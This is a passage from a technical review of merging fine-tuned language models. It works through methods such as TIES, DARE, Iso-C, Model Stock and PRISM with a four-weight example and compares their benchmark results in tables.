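The ratio failed to identify collapsed merges. Zhu merged adapters in a 1.5-billion-weight model strongly enough to ruin its programming ability, then removed the interaction from the network's internal values while it ran. This did not change the programming score in any of the three training runs. In a 7-billion-weight model tested on mathematics and programming benchmarks, the same removal recovered at most 4%. Changing the strength of the updates did change the behaviour. The damage apparently came from each update displacing the network on its own, which fits with total power separating Lee and colleagues' merges better than disagreement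 did.

The ratio also couldn't rank merging methods. Four methods differed by 0.6 to 0.9 in how well they preserved behaviour, but by at most 0.015 in the ratio when Zhu compared them against a common reference. When Zhu judged each method against its own reference, the best method had the highest interference in the smaller model, but not in the model with 7 billion weights. Comparing the network's internal values ranked the methods correctly, or nearly so, in both models.

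The evidence is limited because all the parents were rank-16 LoRA adapters and the larger model met the study's definition of collapse in only one of three runs. Zhu also found that the cosine between task vectors had a correlation of only 0.25 with the interference ratio on nine pairs held back from the analysis, but a correlation with that ratio is weak evidence about collapse.

### Predicting which method will work best

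SimMerge, a selector built by Bolton and colleagues, handles the easier problem of choosing a merge method for a pair of models, assuming the developer will merge them. The options are LERP, SLERP and a sign-consistent merge, which averages two values if they have the same sign and otherwise keeps the larger one. A small neural network estimates how well each method would do on the target task, using measures of the pair's similarity in weights, internal values, attention patterns and predicted words.

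The team trained the selector on 240 merges of specialists in programming, mathematics, multilingual questions and the use of retrieved information. LERP was best in 96, SLERP in 88 and the sign-consistent merge in 56. On 60 new pairs, the selector picked the best method in 87.5% of the cases where that was LERP, 82.8% where it was SLERP and 68.2% where it was the sign-consistent merge.

The table shows how much of the gap to the specialist each method closed. A negative number means the merge did worse than the other parent.

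| Specialist's task | LERP | SLERP | Sign-consistent merge | SimMerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 69.0% | 53.3% | 23.6% | 84.2% |
| Mathematics | 61.5% | 72.2% | 83.3% | 94.3% |
| Multilingual questions | 37.1% | 12.9% | −10.2% | 46.9% |
| Retrieved information | −0.4% | 23.0% | 6.4% | 34.8% |
| Average | 41.8% | 40.4% | 25.8% | 65.0% |

The new pairs had not appeared in training, but the individual models in them may have, so the selector could have learned what suits particular models. A test on three-way merges of a 111-billion-weight model is more convincing, because the selector was trained only on 7-billion-weight models. Its merges scored 7.8% below the specialists, while the best single method scored 12.4% below.

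The reasons for the selector's choices are unclear. SLERP tended to do best when the parents' predicted words differed more, and the sign-consistent merge tended to do best when their attention patterns were similar. Bolton and colleagues contradict themselves on the cosine between whole weights, linking a high cosine to LERP's success in one passage and to its failure in another. The selector's estimate could in principle warn that every method will do badly, but the published results cover only the choice between methods.

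### Matching the forecast to the failure

The results of Lee and colleagues and Gilestro seem to conflict. For two parents, the interference score is proportional to the distance between their task vectors, yet distance predicted nothing in the 39 LoRA pairs. A difference in the range of distances probably explains the conflict. The scores of the 22 merges run from 0.002 to 5.19, and the collapses that the score caught are all at the top of that range. Small adapters trained on puzzles are unlikely to reach such high scores, so their distances carry little information, and good pairs differ from bad ones in whether their answers conflict.

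Measuring how often the parents disagree can also miss a failed merge. Math and Coder each solved more than four fifths of the school mathematics problems, so both must have been right on well over half. That agreement would have suggested a fairly compatible pair, yet their merge failed on most of the problems. Conversely, two lightly trained models that sort lists in opposite orders could have a very low interference score, and merging them could still ruin their answers.

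A developer can therefore check for collapse by measuring the size of the updates, and for contradiction by comparing answers on shared prompts. When measuring size, it helps to compute total power as well as the interference score, because total power predicted the two collapses that the score missed and both can be computed in the same pass over the weights.

Neither check forecasts dilution. Lee and colleagues call a merge harmless if it does not perform worse than the base, but such a merge can still lose what its parents learned. Their merge of six public specialists had one of the lowest scores, 0.005, and averaged 68.0% against the base's 68.1%. With six parents and c = 1/6, each task vector entered the merge at no more than 1/36 of its trained strength.

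## Methods meant to protect skills, and what they recover

A plain average dilutes each task vector, lets opposite changes to the same weight cancel, and still moves the model too far if the task vectors are very long. Researchers have proposed many ways to alter the task vectors to avoid these losses. An example with four weights shows how the main ones work. Suppose that fine-tuning changed the weights, in thousandths, by

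A = (8, 4, 1, 0) and B = (2, −3, 0, 10)

Both parents changed weight 1 in the same direction and weight 2 in opposite directions, and only B changed weight 4. Averaging their changes gives (5, 0.5, 0.5, 5), which halves B's large change to weight 4 and nearly erases both parents' changes to weight 2.

### Tuning the strength

Task arithmetic with strength λ = 1 gives (10, 1, 1, 10). This undoes the dilution of weight 4, but it moves weight 1 farther than either parent did. Weight 2 moves by only 1, when A needed 4 and B needed −3. Because λ scales every weight's change equally, no value of λ can repair weight 2 for either parent without overshooting on other weights.

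### Trimming and choosing a sign

TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, introduced, treats each weight separately:

1. Trim. Keep the largest entries of each task vector and set the rest to zero. Keeping half of them leaves A = (8, 4, 0, 0) and B = (0, −3, 0, 10).
2. Elect a sign. Add the trimmed entries for each weight and take the sign of the total. For weight 2 the total is 4 − 3 = 1, so the sign is positive.
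3. Merge. Average only the non-zero entries that have the elected sign. The result is (8, 4, 0, 10), which the developer can still multiply by λ.

The last step counters dilution by leaving a parent out of the average for any weight it didn't change. The vote prevents cancellation, but it discards the losing parent's change. B needed −3 at weight 2 and gets +4, which is worse for B than the plain average. With only two parents, the one that changed the weight more always wins the vote.

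Trimming is safe if small changes matter little, and Yadav and colleagues found that specialists did about as well with only the largest 20% of their changes as with all of them. In their tests on CLIP and the language model T5, tuned TIES merges scored 0.7 to 3.6 points higher than tuned task arithmetic, but 7.5 to 15.3 points lower than a single model trained on all the tasks. On T5-large, for example, weight averaging scored 59.6, task arithmetic 73.3, TIES 76.9 and joint training 88.1.

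### Dropping changes at random

DARE, from Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the survivors by 1 − p. An entry δ keeps its value on average, because

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

Each output of a layer adds up the effects of thousands of weights, so many of the random errors from dropping changes cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the weight changes in their specialists with little loss, and 99% in a 70-billion-weight model. When they didn't divide the remaining changes by the fraction kept, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably hurt performance.

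Sparse task vectors were expected to interfere less. When each entry is dropped with probability p = 0.9, two parents change the same weight only 1% of the time. But averaged over many random draws, the merge is the same as without dropping, and each draw adds noise around that average. In the quadratic estimate of merging damage, this noise can only raise the expected loss. At p = 0.5, one possible draw in the example leaves (16, 0, 2, 0) and (0, −6, 0, 20), which average to (8, −3, 1, 10). Another draw would give a quite different merge.

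Yu and colleagues report that DARE often preserved or improved the results of other merging methods on small language models. On larger models, the main gains they report are relative to a parent model. For example, a merge of an instruction-following model and a programming model beat the programming parent by 19.57% on a coding test. This comparison doesn't show how much the dropping itself contributed.

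The noise also makes the update longer. Dropping with p = 0.9 multiplies the expected squared length of each task vector by ten. For two equally long task vectors with a cosine of 0.26, like those of Qwen's Math and Coder models, the merged update should therefore be

√((10 + 10 + 2 × 0.26) / (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.26)) ≈ 2.85

times as long as the plain average. Lee and colleagues measured exactly this ratio, and the merge's perplexity rose to 790,000. Yu and colleagues had warned of such failures. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changed weights by less than 0.002, but continued pretraining could change them by about 0.03, and DARE then stopped working.

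DELLA combines ideas from both methods. It drops small changes more often than large ones and then keeps the changes that agree in sign.

### Merging directions instead of single weights

Other methods treat each layer's update as a matrix. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into directions, each of which turns one pattern of inputs into one pattern of outputs. Its singular value is the strength of that effect. If the four weights form a matrix with two rows, the sum of the two updates is

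[10 1; 1 10]

with singular values 11 and 9. Iso-C replaces all the singular values with their mean, here 10, which gives [10 0; 0 10]. In real updates a few directions usually dominate, often because several parents share them, so evening out the values strengthens directions that only one parent needs.

TSV-Merge, named after task singular vectors, reduces the overlap between parents. With T parents, it keeps the strongest 1/T of each parent's directions, rotates them so that directions from different parents are perpendicular, and adds them up. In the example, it keeps one direction from each parent and produces about (9.0, 0.2, −0.9, 10.4). However, the rotation moves each parent's directions away from the ones learned in training.

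These methods do well on images. *Learning Not to Interfere* (Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues, 2026) merged eight specialists built on the smallest CLIP model. Task arithmetic reached 71.1% accuracy and TIES 75.0%, while TSV-Merge reached 85.7% and a variant of Iso-C 86.7%. The specialists averaged 92.8%.

### Shrinking towards the base

Model Stock addresses the size of the update. It multiplies the average task vector of N parents by

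t = N cos φ / (1 + (N − 1) cos φ)

where φ is the average angle between their task vectors. The idea is that models fine-tuned for the same task scatter around a common centre, so if they agree only a little, most of what each one learned is noise. In the example the cosine is 0.04 and t is 0.08, so the merge is (0.4, 0.04, 0.04, 0.4), almost the base model. For parents with different skills, a cosine near zero is normal, and Model Stock discards both skills along with the noise.

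The methods differ greatly in how far they move the example's four weights.

| Method | Merged change | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (5, 0.5, 0.5, 5) | 7.1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (10, 1, 1, 10) | 14.2 |
| TIES, half kept | (8, 4, 0, 10) | 13.4 |
| DARE, one draw at p = 0.5 | (8, −3, 1, 10) | 13.2 |
| TSV-Merge | (9.0, 0.2, −0.9, 10.4) | 13.8 |
| Iso-C | (10, 0, 0, 10) | 14.1 |
| Model Stock | (0.4, 0.04, 0.04, 0.4) | 0.6 |

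A fair test has to tune the strength of each method. Otherwise it may only compare long updates with short ones.

### Specialists trained for a benchmark

He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, trained their own specialists because public models vary in quality and often mix several skills. They started from eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Four were only pretrained, and the other four were their instruction-tuned versions. They fine-tuned each model separately for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual questions, programming and safety, which gave 40 specialists. Each merge combined the five specialists that shared a base model.

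The score for a skill is the merged model's result divided by the specialist's. General ability is the merged model's result on six unrelated tests divided by the base model's. The table shows the averages of these scores as percentages.

| Method | Skill kept, pretrained bases | Skill kept, instruction-tuned bases | General ability kept, all bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 73.5 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
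| Task arithmetic, tuned | 79.8 | 94.6 | 88.3 |
| TIES | 74.6 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| DARE | 76.0 | 90.2 | 87.1 |
| Localize-and-Stitch, without training data | 81.6 | 96.7 | 89.8 |

Localize-and-Stitch keeps the largest changes of each parent, as TIES does, but when the kept changes fall on the same weight, it averages them rather than choosing a sign by vote. In the four-weight example, it would give (8, 0.5, 0, 10). It did better than TIES on both kinds of base, so the sign vote may add little beyond trimming.

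The type of base model mattered more than the merging method. Switching from pretrained to instruction-tuned bases raised the score of plain averaging by 19 points, while the best method in the table beat plain averaging by 8 points on pretrained bases and 4 on instruction-tuned ones. He and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives the specialists a longer shared training history and so keeps their weights closer together. An instruction-tuned base can also already do more of the tasks, so less of the specialists' performance depends on their task vectors.

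Stronger updates tended to preserve skills but reduce general ability. Task arithmetic kept more skill than the plain average but less general ability. For tuning, He and colleagues tried 30 settings each for TIES and DARE and 10 for task arithmetic, and testing them could take longer than the merging itself. They recommend starting with the plain average, which needs no tuning.

### Public models merged at random

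The parents in MergeBench had clearly separate tasks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) instead merged a mix of models from Hugging Face. They chose twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models, including medical, financial and Italian models and one that evaluates offers on the television show *Shark Tank*. They merged 15 random groups of each size (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models), as well as all twelve, and scored every merge on 16 general tests.

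The table shows how the merges compared with the base, averaged over the four model families.

| Method | Merges of 2 parents that beat the base | Change from the base, 2 parents (points) | Change from the base, 12 parents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 49% | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | 53% | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TIES | 78% | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | 22% | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | 33% | −0.47 | −5.36 |

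A quarter of the individual fine-tuned models beat their base, yet every task-arithmetic merge of six or more did. Hitit and colleagues conclude that task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, is the only one that reliably improves the base. They also tested a technique that strengthens the weaker directions of a merged update. Combined with task arithmetic, it did badly with two parents, and with twelve it did about as well as task arithmetic alone.

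The settings explain much of this ranking. The study's version of task arithmetic divides the sum of the parents' changes by the number of parents, so it is a plain average. Without the division, accuracy fell quickly as the strength increased. The team ran TIES at a strength of 0.1 because its accuracy fell as the strength rose from 0.1 to 1.9. They suggest that the merged update grows too long because trimming and sign voting prevent unrelated changes from cancelling.

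Iso-C and TSV-Merge moved the weights 100 to more than 300 units from the base, while the other methods generally stayed within 50. Iso-C cannot lengthen an update by itself, because it makes the singular values equal while keeping their sum fixed, which gives the shortest possible matrix. The extra length probably came from adding the task vectors without dividing by their number. The sum of twelve task vectors is twelve times as long as their average. The failures in the study may therefore come from applying strong updates to unrelated public models, rather than from the subspace methods themselves.

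A one-point gain is also weak evidence about whether the merge kept the parents' skills. With twelve parents, each task vector is added at a twelfth of its strength, which should badly weaken most specialized abilities. The sixteen tests measure general knowledge and reasoning, so the gain may come from behaviors that many of the fine-tuned models share.

Hitit and colleagues also report that merges often beat the best single parent. This comparison is unreliable because, for every base model, their table includes individual models that score higher than the supposed best parent. For Qwen3-4B, 75% of the individual models do.

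In a smaller experiment, merging three medical and three mathematical models gave almost the same scores in each field as merging only the three from that field. Adding parents with unrelated skills apparently did little harm. But the experiment compared merges only with other merges, so it doesn't measure how much skill each specialist lost in merging.

### PRISM and the Math and Coder collapse

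None of these methods fixed the merge of Qwen2.5 Math and Coder that collapsed under plain averaging. TIES averaged 61.1 on the six general tests and DELLA 60.3, both well below the base. Model Stock cut the update to 41% of the average and still lost 14.8 points. Iso-C collapsed at its default strength but averaged 66.6 at a fifth of that strength.

Lee and colleagues designed PRISM for such pairs. It averages the task vectors first and then removes small changes from the average. For a layer with n weights, the threshold is

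σ √(2 ln n)

where σ² is the layer's mean interference, the variance that also sets the team's forecasting score. PRISM sets any averaged change smaller than the threshold to zero and brings larger ones closer to zero by the threshold amount. It then multiplies the result by the coefficient c, as in their plain average.

In the four-weight example, the interference values are 9, 12.25, 0.25 and 25, so σ is 3.4 and the threshold is 5.7. The largest averaged change is 5, so PRISM deletes every change and returns the base model. The Math and Coder merge came close to this, with a threshold that would have kept only 0.01% of the changes. A safety rule instead kept the largest 0.1% in each weight matrix, reduced in size. This fixed share, not the measured interference, determined how much survived in every layer, and doubling or tripling the threshold gave exactly the same weights.

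The table compares the PRISM merge with its parents and the base. The mathematics and programming columns show the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Mean of six general tests | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.0 | 83.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| Math parent | 61.5 | 83.8 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Coder parent | 64.8 | 82.4 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
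| Plain average, c = 0.5 | 49.5 | 23.0 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 65.8 | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

PRISM prevented the collapse, but it didn't combine the skills. It solved 30.2% of the harder mathematics problems, far below the Math parent and 8 points below the base model, and it scored slightly below the base model on the other two problem sets. The team varied the strength of PRISM and four other methods, and no merge solved more than 32.6% of the harder problems.

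PRISM's merge scored well on the general tests because it barely changed the base. Its update was 2.2% as long as the plain average. As a control, Lee and colleagues scaled the whole average down uniformly to the same length. The scaled average had a mean score of 68.1 on the six tests, against PRISM's 67.8. At c = 1, the scaled average scored 68.0 and PRISM scored 64.8.

PRISM's one advantage over the control was in programming. With chat-formatted prompts, it solved 65.9% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 62.8% for the base and 62.2% for the control. Its lead over the base was only five problems out of 164.

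PRISM also fails to repair some collapsed merges. If less than a tenth of the interference comes from opposing signs, it skips thresholding, assuming that the changes belong to one specialist and are useful. Both collapses that the interference score missed met this condition, so PRISM returned the plain average and they remained collapsed. On harmless pairs, it can discard gains from merging. A merge of two Llama specialists scored 62.6 with plain averaging, 59.6 with PRISM and 59.3 without merging. The team therefore recommends PRISM only above their danger threshold. It kept all five merges above that threshold within half a point of the base, but a developer who notices the danger can get about the same general ability by not merging.

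### Preparing the parents before the merge

Avoiding interference during training may be easier than removing it from finished task vectors. Ramesh and colleagues took a model specialized in reading house numbers, kept its task vector at full strength, and added the task vectors of seven other image specialists. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. Dilution can't explain the loss, because the model's own task vector was not scaled down.

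Their remedy, Resolving Interference, trains each parent a little more before merging. For parent A, it minimises

KL(parent A ‖ adapted model) on A's inputs + λ × KL(base ‖ adapted model) on the other tasks' inputs

KL divergence measures how far one model's predicted probabilities are from another's. The first term preserves A's answers on its own task. The second makes the adapted model behave like the base everywhere else, which is what weight disentanglement requires. The training needs inputs from all the tasks but not the correct answers for them. When the researchers added the adapted task vectors to the house-number specialist, its accuracy fell only to 94.9%.

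They then adapted specialists from MergeBench. The table shows scores for the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct merges with and without adaptation. AdaMerging chooses each layer's coefficient to make the merged model as confident as possible on unlabelled inputs.

| Model | Instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Safety | Multilingual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 60.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 | 84.6 | 46.5 | 66.5 |
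| Task arithmetic | 48.8 | 59.1 | 81.1 | 90.9 | 45.8 | 65.1 |
| Task arithmetic, adapted parents | 55.1 | 61.4 | 81.3 | 92.0 | 44.9 | 66.9 |
| AdaMerging | 18.1 | 57.7 | 84.0 | 90.3 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| AdaMerging, adapted parents | 60.1 | 61.4 | 83.4 | 93.7 | 45.9 | 68.9 |

Adaptation improved the average score of all five merging methods tested, on both Llama and Gemma. The gain over the best merge of unadapted parents was 2.9 points for Llama and 0.8 for Gemma. AdaMerging benefited most, probably because a model can be confident and still fail to follow instructions.

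The adapted merges beat the specialists' average partly because every merge beat the safety specialist on the safety test. That test measures exaggerated refusal, so a merge that weakens the specialist's refusals could score higher. With this test excluded, adaptation raised task arithmetic's average from 58.7 to 60.7, still below the specialists' 62.0, while adapted AdaMerging reached 62.7. The gap was wider on images, where the best adapted merge scored 84.3% and the specialists 91.3% with twenty tasks and the smallest CLIP model.

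The method adapted the parents on unlabelled test inputs, which could have inflated the results, but on the image tasks training images worked equally well. Even 5% of the unlabelled data helped, and unrelated photographs gave about half the gain. Adaptation took about six minutes on one graphics processor for each of eight small image models, and 500 training steps for each language model.

The method works best when a developer controls the parents, or can at least retrain them, and knows in advance which tasks the merge will cover. It can't reconcile parents that answer the same prompts differently, because on a shared prompt the first term would preserve A's answer while the second would pull it towards the base model's.

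### When to train jointly or route instead

Joint training is usually a stronger choice than merging when one developer has all the data, the tasks don't conflict, and the data can form a balanced mixture. In MergeBench, He and colleagues found that jointly trained models did better than merges on the trained skills under these conditions. Joint training takes about as much compute as training the specialists separately, so merging saves compute mainly when the specialists already exist. Adding a skill later requires another round of joint training. The jointly trained models in MergeBench also often lost more of the base model's general ability than the merges did.

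Routing each question to the right parent is more attractive when the parents are far from their base model or their skills depend heavily on fine-tuning. With the Qwen parents, it would solve 53.6% of the harder mathematics problems and 59.8% of the programming problems, compared with 30.2% and 51.2% for PRISM. Routing also beat averaging on Gilestro's hard puzzles.

Keeping both Qwen parents ready takes about 30 gigabytes of memory, since a model with seven billion weights needs about 15 at 16-bit precision. Each question still runs through only one parent, apart from the small amount of computation needed to choose it. LoRA specialists can share one copy of the base, so storing many of them takes little extra space, which weakens the case for merging.

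A router also has to identify which parent a question needs. A request that needs two skills, such as writing a program to solve a word problem, may suit neither parent. Mixing the parents' outputs for each token, as Pari and colleagues did, requires running both parents' layers.
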